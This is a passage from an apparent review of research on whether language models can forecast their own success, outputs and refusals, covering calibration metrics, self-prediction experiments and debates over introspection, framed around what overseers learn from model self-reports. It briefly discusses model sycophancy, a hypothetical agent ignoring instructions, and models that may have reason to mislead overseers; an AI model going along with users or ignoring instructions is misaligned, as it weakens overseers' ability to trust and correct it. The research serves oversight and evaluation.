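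Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, moving its signed bias from +0.31 to −0.10 during the same attempts. GPT's average fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Kaddour and colleagues call this decline "cold feet". For GPT and Claude, the growing doubt was almost useless for telling successes from failures, because confidence fell by similar amounts in both. Claude's fell slightly more on its successes. Gemini's discrimination improved from 0.49 to 0.64.

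Several differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite drifts. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent that was doing the work, in the same conversation. Kaddour and colleagues questioned an onlooker and prompted it to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. The models and tasks also differed.

### Before the work and after it

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before and after each attempt. Beforehand, a copy of the model could read the task and explore the code, but could not run or change anything. Afterward, another copy reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and estimated the chance that it solved the task. In a variant of the review, they told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

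The estimates beforehand are like P(IK), and the reviews are like P(True).

| Model and success rate | Estimate | Signed bias | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | +0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| | Review | +0.39 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| | Bug-hunting review | +0.26 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | +0.77 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Review | +0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
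| | Bug-hunting review | +0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | +0.37 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| | Review | +0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | Bug-hunting review | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

In the paper's ordinary reviews, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but its success rate was 22%. Before the work, its average estimate was 99%.

For all three models, estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures better than the ordinary reviews did. This is surprising because the reviewers could read the same code and also see the patch, and extra information should not hurt a forecaster that uses it well. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might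 not know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer gave 82% because the code was tidy and seemed logical, but the patch failed.

The evidence that forecasts made beforehand generally discriminate better than later reviews is weak. GPT's discrimination was 0.62 beforehand (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 in its reviews (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 beforehand and 0.42 to 0.67 for reviews. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Claude's forecasts beforehand were not clearly better than chance. The earlier estimate discriminated better for all three models, but that would happen about one time in eight even if timing made no difference. It would happen more often if the models' results were correlated, which is likely because they attempted the same tasks.

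Barkan and colleagues' results also count against a general rule. Four of their ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after their first tool call. Unlike a reviewer with only the patch, the agent making the final estimate had done the work and had a record of its difficulties.

Asking the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. The share of failing patches that received an estimate of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. One failing patch was a one-line change that added a book identifier to a search. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

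The new prompt could lower the average estimate without helping the reviewers find the right bugs. It lowered GPT's estimates about equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failing patches would mean that Claude and Gemini got better at telling good patches from bad, but with only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant.

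A preference for their own work also doesn't fully explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave GPT's patches higher estimates than Gemini's, and both were overconfident about each set of patches.

### What subtracting a constant would repair

An overseer who knows that Gemini's reviews average 77% and that 22% of its patches work could subtract 55 points from every estimate. The average would then be right. The effect on the Brier score follows from a standard identity:

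Brier score = (signed bias)² + variance of (forecast − outcome).

Subtracting the same amount from every forecast can remove the squared bias but leaves the variance unchanged. Gemini's score would fall from 0.65 to about 0.65 − 0.55², or 0.35. That is a large improvement, but an overseer who ignored the reviews and gave every patch a 22% chance of working would do better, scoring 0.17. Gemini's estimates vary a great deal, and almost none of that variation is related to whether the patch works, so it only adds error.

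The subtraction would also leave the order of the patches unchanged, so discrimination would still be 0.51. If the overseer accepted the half of the patches with the highest estimates, the overseer would get about 11 of the 22 that work, the same as from choosing half at random. Some of the corrected numbers would not be probabilities, since an estimate of 40% would become −15%.

Gemini's forecasts before it starts work are a purer example of error in the average forecast. Nearly all of them are close to 99%, so subtracting 77 points would bring them close to 22%. This would lower the Brier score from 0.77 to about 0.18, but Gemini would then resemble the flat forecaster from the first section, right on average and useless for deciding which tasks to assign.

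GPT's forecasts before starting work are more useful once corrected. Subtracting 35 percentage points from each forecast would lower their Brier score from 0.33 to about 0.21, slightly better than the 0.23 from always forecasting GPT's success rate. The corrected forecasts would therefore help a little in distinguishing the tasks GPT will complete from those it won't.

These calculations are a best case, because they use the same 100 tasks to set the size of the correction and to test it. On other tasks, even the direction of the bias may differ, as it did for P(IK).

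### Models that underestimate themselves

Newer models have also been overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026), a comparison of small and large models on two sets of command-line tasks, asked each model for its chance of success before it took any action. Every model was overconfident on both sets. On the easier set, the gap between forecast and success rate ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, every model lowered its forecasts, but by less than its success rate fell.

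In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) studied fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on engineering tasks that take hours. After each run, the model read the log and predicted its score, from 0 to 100, on test cases it had never seen. All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time. Only 55% of the ranges did, and almost all the others were too high, with the true score below the range in 44% of runs.

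Most of this error seems to come from the models predicting too small a drop in score on new cases. They predicted scores 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the ones they could test, but the actual drop was 18 points. In half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its solution would not generalize, but the forecasts in those runs were as far off as in the others.

Their ordering was much better than Gemini's in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. An overseer who submitted the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight at the same task would capture 41% of the possible gain from choosing the best attempt instead of a random one. Using actual scores on the visible cases would capture 50%. A model's forecasts can therefore be useful for choosing between attempts even when they are badly wrong about how good the attempts are.

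On December 5, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reported results in the opposite direction. Variengien asked recent models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and their estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a score similar to that of Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

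Variengien describes these as quick experimental results. They measure whether a model can place itself on the index, not whether it can forecast its success on a task. To place itself, a model needs information about how the scale works and which model it is. With no system prompt, the models could identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or whether they belonged to a larger or smaller line. A model that misidentifies itself as a predecessor may report that predecessor's score correctly but still be wrong about its own.

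Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come mainly from what they have read about older AI systems, and that they remember little of the hard tasks they solved in training. Letting the models use the web and test their own abilities barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and concluded that it must be a newer model.

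Across the two sets of results, Fable 5.2 underrates itself on a general scale of ability and overrates itself on engineering work it has just finished, so the direction of its bias depends on what it is asked. That seems reasonable if it draws on different evidence for each question. To judge its general ability, the model relies on what it has read about AI systems, most of which is out of date. When it judges a specific piece of work, it sees a solution that looks good and few signs of what might go wrong.

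Agents' forecasts of their running time are also pessimistic. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then compared the forecasts with their times in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66%, and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. Sol's forecasts were typically about three times the actual time. This factor was similar for short and long tasks, so dividing the forecasts by three would remove much of the error. Yet Sol Ultra, a version of the same model, was far too optimistic about settling geometry conjectures, as the previous section described.

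The choice of tasks can also reverse the direction of the bias, because a forecast that is the same for every task is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Real forecasts vary, but often less than actual success rates do, which is why Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Researchers who build benchmarks usually look for hard tasks. Cole and colleagues, for example, rejected tasks that a leading agent already did too well on. Task selection may therefore explain some of the overconfidence in these studies, but not all of it, since Gemini's average forecast of 99% would be too high on almost any set of tasks.

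Newer models may well be less overconfident, as the trend among the Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment suggests. But generation alone can't explain why current models overestimate themselves in some forecasts and underestimate themselves in others. An overseer who corrects every forecast for overconfidence could therefore make some of them worse. Trying to correct a model's beliefs about itself could have the same effect. For example, the system prompt in chat products often tells the model its name and version. If that raises the model's estimate of its general ability, as Variengien's explanation implies, it could also raise forecasts for specific tasks, even when those are already too high.

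## Predicting one's own words and choices

A model could predict exactly which patch it will write and still be wrong about whether the patch works, because success also depends on things outside the model. Researchers can remove that complication by asking about behavior with no external standard, such as which animal the model will name or which of two options it will choose, so that the model only has to predict its own output.

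*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. The models it tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are now old, but researchers still disagree about what the results mean.

### Questions about a hypothetical answer

The researchers give a model a prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and record its answer. In a new conversation, they ask the model to suppose it had received that prompt and to name the second character of its response. If the recorded answer was "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". For other prompts, they ask the model whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

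The model is asked to predict a property of its answer because, if asked for the whole answer, it could ignore the word "suppose" and just respond to the prompt. It also has to predict without written reasoning, so it can't write out its answer first and read off the letter.

The recorded answers come from temperature 0, where nearly every answer's actual rate is 0 or 1, so most wrong forecasts are real mistakes rather than effects of random sampling. Without special training, the models did about as well as a forecaster that always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was the only model that did better, and the difference was slight.

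Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples that paired a hypothetical question with the correct property of the model's own answer. They used six sets of prompts for training and six others for testing, and asked about the same properties in both. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then be tested on predicting the second character of its lists of animals. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test sets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

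A model could improve like this just by learning patterns in the examples. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so the difference can't be due to one being a better forecaster in general. More training examples didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

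Self-prediction training also changes a model's behavior, and a model that became more predictable would score higher without any gain in self-knowledge. The advantage remained when the researchers chose prompts on which the trained and untrained models' answers varied about equally.

### How often each answer occurs

Binder and colleagues also tested forecasts at temperature 1, where answers vary. In their example, a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so the second character is "a" in 70% of runs and "e" in 30%. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 20 answers and 20 forecasts, then compared how often each character occurred in the two samples. The predicted probability is how often the model gives a forecast when asked repeatedly, not a percentage it states.

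On lists of animals, the mean absolute deviation between Llama's predicted and actual rates fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained to predict itself. Cross-prediction training, in which a model learns to predict a different one, reduced it only to 21.3. The larger drop is surprising because the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, not how often the alternatives occurred. The second and third most likely answers also occurred at roughly the predicted rates. GPT-4o had similar results for several properties, but Llama's improvements on other properties were smaller.

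This comes close to testing distributional calibration, but the charts group cases by actual rate and show the typical forecast for each group. Forecasts that are too high on some prompts can therefore cancel out forecasts that are too low on others in the same group.

Good calibration of this kind also does little for an overseer who asks only once, because a single "a" or "e" doesn't reveal the rates. The overseer has to ask many times or get the model to state a probability to learn them.

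### Changed behavior and longer answers

If a model's predictions about itself come from facts it memorized in training, they should become outdated when its behavior changes. Binder and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself, using 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples changed how it answered prompts but included no questions about its behavior. They then asked it to predict its answers to new prompts that it now answered differently. Its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old answers 21.7%.

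The model's forecasts of its own behavior had partly adjusted to the change, but almost two-thirds were wrong, and more than a fifth described what the model used to do. An overseer who updates a model can't assume that its self-predictions will fully adjust.

Models were worse at predicting longer answers. Even with training, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suggest an explanation they call self-simulation, in which a model computes its answer in the layers that run before each token. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model might compute "Fuji" in earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. A whole movie review probably requires too much computation to fit into those layers.

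Models also had no advantage at predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, which is one of the behaviors in the paper most relevant to an overseer. Llama, trained on its own behavior, predicted whether it would change its answer when the user replied "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted this with 76.5% accuracy.

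Training a model to predict simple properties of its own answers didn't consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge, such as knowledge of its circumstances, or its ability to coordinate with copies of itself. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on which models succeeded have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know the second letter of a model's answer can run the prompt.

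### Single words and ethical dilemmas

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, without training them to predict themselves. Two of the benchmark's four tasks are forecasts, each with a different kind of target.

In one task, the model reads a creative-writing prompt and predicts a particular word of its response, such as the third. The response is sampled at temperature 0, so the target is a single output, and the score is per-instance accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama 3.3 70B. Even the 60% is hard to judge without knowing how often guessing the most common word at each position would be right. Position also matters because opening words are often easy to guess. The paper's main text describes predictions for the first ten words, but its appendix mentions only the first three.

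The other task asks for a distribution. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept the 196 on which three AI judges disagreed most. Judges who gave one action probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% would disagree enough for a dilemma to qualify. The tested model then responds to each dilemma in three ways:

- It reasons step by step and writes down its probability of taking each action.
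- Without reasoning, it predicts the probabilities it would give after reasoning.
- Without reasoning or any mention of predicting itself, it gives its probabilities immediately.

The researchers average ten responses of each kind. The average after reasoning is the target, and they measure how far the other two are from it using KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If the target probability of one action is t and the forecast is p, the divergence is

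t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is zero when the forecast p equals the actual probability r and grows as they move apart, with especially large penalties for forecasts that are confident and wrong. Under logarithmic scoring, it equals the gap between p's expected score and a perfect forecast's, just as (p − r)² does under the Brier score. For example, if a model's average probability for an action after reasoning is 80%, a prediction of 70% has a divergence of 0.026 and an immediate answer of 50% has a divergence of 0.193, so the prediction is closer to the reasoned conclusion.

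GPT-5.2's predictions had a much lower average divergence than its immediate answers. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model can access conclusions it has not yet reasoned its way to.

The instruction to predict could greatly lower the average divergence just by making the model less confident, even if its predictions contain no information about its later conclusions. If the reasoned average is 60% and the immediate answer is 99%, the divergence is 1.18. A forecast of 50% would lower it to 0.02 without using any information about the dilemma. Pulling the immediate answers toward 50% and comparing the adjusted answers with the predictions would test this.

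Naphade and colleagues' analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, also allows for a simpler explanation. When the model was asked to predict its own answer, its attention spread more widely over the prompt. Copying this attention pattern into the run that produced the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. The researchers suspect that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model could get closer to its reasoned answer by analyzing the ethics more carefully, without using any knowledge of itself.

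The target is also an average of the probabilities that the model writes down after reasoning, not the frequency with which it chooses each action. A model might write "60%" for an action in all ten runs but take that action every time if it had to choose. A forecast of 60% would then have a divergence of zero but understate the actual rate by 40 percentage points. An overseer who wants to know what an agent will do would need to make it choose repeatedly and count the choices.

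Naphade and colleagues also had the models make predictions about each other. Across all four tasks, models were generally more accurate about themselves than other models were about them (p = 0.021). In the remaining two tasks, models infer the prompt or word behind a text instead of making a forecast. Nearly every model scored above 90% on one of these, so it reveals little about how the models differ.

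A smaller experiment suggests how models might learn to predict themselves without practicing such predictions. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. Its predictions improved even though its training had included no such questions. Like the changed version of GPT-4o, the model learned something about its behavior from being trained to produce it.

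### Word associations and hard questions

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) reports more pessimistic results. Of 15 models tested without special training, the best, o4-mini, averaged 73% over three tests, against 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models on other benchmarks, averaged 50%, while the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. Some of these errors are unrelated to self-knowledge, because forecasts in the wrong format counted as incorrect.

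Besides a test of refusals, the benchmark includes one on word associations. A model lists five words that it associates with a target word. In a new session, it sees a set of words and predicts which of them were on its list. The best accuracy was 63%, but always predicting "no" would have been right more than half the time, because the models had listed fewer than half of the words shown. The models predicted that far too many words were on their lists, which gave them a positive signed bias. Each model made only one list per word at its default settings, so some reasonable predictions were marked wrong because they didn't match that particular list.

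In another test, models sorted groups of four exam questions from the easiest for them to the hardest. The true order put correctly answered questions first, then ranked by how many tokens the model had used. Ezra and colleagues scored the share of pairs in the right order, a measure similar to discrimination. Larger models got about 70% and smaller ones about 60%. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than comparable models that didn't. The test had no generic-agent question, so a general sense of which questions are hard could explain most of these scores.

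Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong. One small Llama model wrote a question about the capital of France, with the explanation that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one about the exact value of the gravitational constant. Both then answered correctly, as did nearly all the others. None of the models used the easy solution of making up something random and asking about it later, when a new session would have no memory of it.

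### Does accurate self-prediction require introspection?

Binder and colleagues see their results as evidence of introspection. By their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. In practice, their second model had only examples of the first model's behavior, which they assumed would be roughly as useful as the full training data.

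*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers a different explanation for the advantage. If a model predicts behavior by relying on its own tendencies, it will predict similar models well and itself best, even if it has no special access to its own states. GPT-4o and Llama have different training data and different tendencies, which alone could make each worse at predicting the other than itself.

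To separate introspection from the effect of similarity between models, researchers compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured the probability each model gave to pairs of sentences or words, then asked it which sentence was better English or which word was a better continuation. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. They found no such effect. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, and they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted.

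This weakens Binder and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it. Their models showed a clear advantage only after training, and the 21 models had no such training. The questions also differ, because "Which sentence is better English?" is about English, and a model can answer it correctly without consulting its own probabilities.

The experiment with changed behavior doesn't answer the objection, even though GPT-4o before and after the extra training is nearly the same model. It used only prompts where the two versions gave different answers. On those prompts, the new version is much more similar to itself than to the old one, so similarity would also explain why its predictions match its new answers better. A stronger test would train a near-identical model to predict the original's behavior, then compare its predictions with the original's own on all prompts.

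*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds the requirement that, to count as introspection, a model's process for learning about its internal states must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with as little computation. Song, Lederman and colleagues tested whether models could tell if their temperature setting was high or low after writing a sentence. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and no better than chance. The result also matters for a model's forecasts of how often it will give a particular answer, because those rates depend on the temperature.

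The cost requirement, applied strictly, is hard for self-prediction to meet, because an outsider can run a short prompt with about as much computation as asking for a forecast takes, and see the answer directly. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access in larger models with training.

Other researchers define introspection by how the model produces its report. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models could detect "thoughts" that experimenters had injected into their networks, and found that they sometimes could (Quanta Magazine, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts*, 2026). Lindsey's paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), sets four criteria for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That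 influence must be internal, so the model can't infer the state from its own output. Finally, the report must come from an internal representation of the state. For example, the model must represent having a thought about love, rather than turn an impulse to say "love" directly into the word.

Binder and colleagues' trained models partly meet the first two criteria, since their forecasts were better than other models' and partly followed a change in behavior. They seem to meet the third, because they forecast without first writing an answer. They may not meet the fourth, because a model that computes "Fuji" and then extracts the "u" can use its answer without representing that this would be its answer.

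Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make a similar objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They argue that a test of introspection must rule out both that the model could get the answer from the input alone and that it uses its internal states in the ordinary way, without representing anything about them. A model that labels a movie review as positive also uses its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. They think Binder and colleagues' result rules out the first possibility but not the second, because the model may be simulating its own answer.

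Their experiments show why both checks matter. In some earlier studies, models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input words, before the network had processed them, and these classifiers did as well as the models or better. The researchers also repeated the injection test with an added condition in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported an injection in this condition too. Even when the models could also choose "manipulated by the prompt", they couldn't reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

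*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large open models could detect that a concept had been injected into their activations but couldn't reliably identify it. The most common wrong guess for both was "apple". *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the model reports where in the text the experimenters changed its activations, or that they changed nothing. The visible text stays the same, so the model can't find the answer there. Self-prediction experiments lack this safeguard, because the hypothetical prompt is always visible and may contain enough clues for an outsider to predict the model's behavior.

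In *LLM Introspection* (December 4, 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of concept-injection research and repeated its experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can fully examine, so Shiller thinks those developers should have to show that their models are different. The review is about detecting injected concepts, so it bears only indirectly on how to interpret self-prediction.

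Binder and colleagues showed that trained models can use information about their own simple answers that a different model failed to learn from the same examples. It is still unclear whether a nearly identical model could have learned it, and the experiments do not show that the models were monitoring their own states.

### What an overseer loses without introspection

For prompts like those in the test, an accurate forecast is equally useful to an overseer whether the model produced it through introspection or from general knowledge of language models. This applies, for example, when a model predicts that it will go along with the user 75% of the time and it does.

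Forecasts based on general knowledge about AI agents are less accurate when the model is unusual. Suppose most agents ignore a certain instruction in 2% of runs, but a quirk of training makes one agent ignore it in 30%. Its forecast from general knowledge would be 2%, which is 28 percentage points too low. Asking it about a generic agent would get the same answer, so that wouldn't reveal the error. Introspection could help, because the cause is in the model, not in anything it has read about AI agents.

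If an update changes a model's dispositions, forecasts based on them should change too, as GPT-4o's partly did. If Variengien is right that models' beliefs about themselves come mainly from text about older systems, many of their forecasts won't change. Forecasts based on clues in the prompt can also change when the behavior doesn't, as when models reported a high temperature because they had been asked for a crazy sentence.

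An overseer doesn't need a model's introspection if another model can predict its behavior equally well. The overseer can then use a model that is cheaper or has less reason to mislead. To predict Llama's sycophancy, an overseer would have done slightly better using GPT-4o than Llama itself.

Introspection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Even if introspection explains why Llama was better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's own simple answers, Llama was still wrong about more than half of them.

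## Predicting refusals

People have practical reasons to know in advance whether a model will refuse a request. In automated work with several steps, a single refusal can stop the job. An overseer concerned about misuse worries instead that the model will answer a request it was expected to refuse.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tests how well models predict their own refusals. Gondil assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful, then added two paraphrases of each for a total of 900. Each model first read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation. An automated classifier labeled each response as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and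 the main analysis counts the first two as refusals.

Gondil tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. All four now have successors.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Gondil analyzes the predictions with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a forecaster distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily it answers "yes". The theory assumes that each request gives the forecaster some impression of how likely a refusal is. The strength of this impression follows one bell curve for requests the model will refuse and another, overlapping curve for requests it will answer. The forecaster predicts refusal whenever the impression is stronger than some cutoff.

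The *hit rate* H is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted. The *false-alarm rate* F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal. The *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The *criterion* is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves:

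c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the model predicts refusal too readily.

Suppose a model predicts 90% of its refusals and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its d′ is 2.56 and its c is 0. If it then predicts refusal more readily, so that its hit rate rises to 98% and its false-alarm rate to 31%, d′ stays almost the same but c falls to −0.78.

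Sensitivity measures discrimination. The criterion, c, is related to signed bias but, unlike signed bias, does not depend on how common refusals are. If the first model in the example refuses 100 of 1,000 requests, it will correctly predict 90 of those refusals and wrongly predict that it will refuse 90 of the other 900 requests. It predicts 180 refusals in all, so its signed bias is +8 percentage points even though c is 0.

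| Model | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 |

Llama had the second-highest sensitivity and the lowest accuracy. It distinguished the two kinds of request but predicted far too many refusals.

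### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer 3 times, so its signed bias was (60 − 3)/900, or about +6 percentage points. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted refusal 45 times and an answer 55 times, for a bias of about −1 point. GPT-5.2 made more errors in total (100 versus 63), but most of them canceled out. It was therefore the better forecaster by mean-unbiasedness, although Sonnet 4 predicted individual cases more accurately.

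Which model's predictions are more useful depends on what they are used for. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 refused about 360 of the 900 requests and predicted about 350 refusals, while Sonnet 4 refused about 235 and predicted about 292. GPT-5.2's predictions therefore give a better estimate of the total number of refusals. But when Sonnet 4 predicted that it would answer, it did so more than 99% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.2, so its predictions would be better for choosing requests that won't stall an automated job, despite their bias.

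A model doesn't have to give up one standard to meet the other. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, and its sensitivity and criterion imply a bias of less than one point.

Accuracy also depends on how often a model refuses. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) scores self-predictions by their improvement over a simple rule based only on how common each outcome is. In Gondil's experiment, always predicting that the model would answer would have been right about 74% of the time for Sonnet 4 and 60% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4's own predictions were 19 percentage points more accurate than this rule, and GPT-5.2's were 29 points more accurate. Both models reduced the rule's error rate by nearly the same proportion, 73% for Sonnet 4 and 72% for GPT-5.2.

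### Near the boundary

Gondil also grouped requests by how often the model had refused different versions of them. Accuracy fell sharply for requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

| How often the model refused | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
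| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Much of this drop would happen even if the forecaster knew the refusal rates exactly. If a model refuses one in three versions of a request, a forecaster that doesn't know which one can be right at most 66.7% of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy in the two middle groups was very close to that. The Claude models did better, probably because they detected some of the wording differences that affected the outcome.

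The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for the whole test. GPT-5.2 gave mixed responses to 75 of the 300 requests. A forecaster that predicted each request's more common outcome for all of its versions would have been right 91.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2 was about three points below that. The Claude models gave mixed responses to between 32 and 38 requests, so their ceiling was about 96%. Sonnet 4.5 nearly reached it, and Sonnet 4 was about three points below. GPT-5.2's lower accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from its less consistent behavior, and is weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

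Gondil also reports that GPT-5.2's sensitivity (d′) fell by 71%, from 1.78 for requests it consistently answered to 0.51 for those it refused 20–40% of the time. This comparison is less sound than the comparison of accuracies. The first group contains no refusals, so its hit rate is undefined. A standard correction for extreme values sets it to exactly 50%, so d′ depends only on the false alarm rate. In the second group, all the requests have about the same refusal rate, so even a forecaster that knew the rates would make the same prediction for each request and have a d′ of 0.

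Llama's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its d′ and c imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, but it wrongly predicted refusal for 31% of the versions in the lowest group. With a false-alarm rate of 31%, its d′ would be closer to 2.8, which is still higher than GPT-5.2's.

### How rare is real ambiguity?

Gondil found that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models' behavior is rarely truly ambiguous. But three versions of a request can only give a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the study's design leaves the 40–60% range nearly empty. The one exception, a question about explosives that Sonnet 4.5 refused half the time, must have had an even number of recorded results.

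If a request's true refusal rate is 50%, all three versions will still get the same outcome a quarter of the time, making the request look consistent, and the rest of the time it will land in one of the middle groups. No other rate produces mixed results as often. If chance alone were responsible, GPT-5.2's 75 mixed requests would therefore imply about 100 with unpredictable outcomes, or more if their rates were further from 50%, which is at least a third of the test. The same calculation gives roughly 43 to 51 for the Claude models. Differences in wording could explain some of the mixed results, and separating the two causes would require running identical prompts repeatedly.

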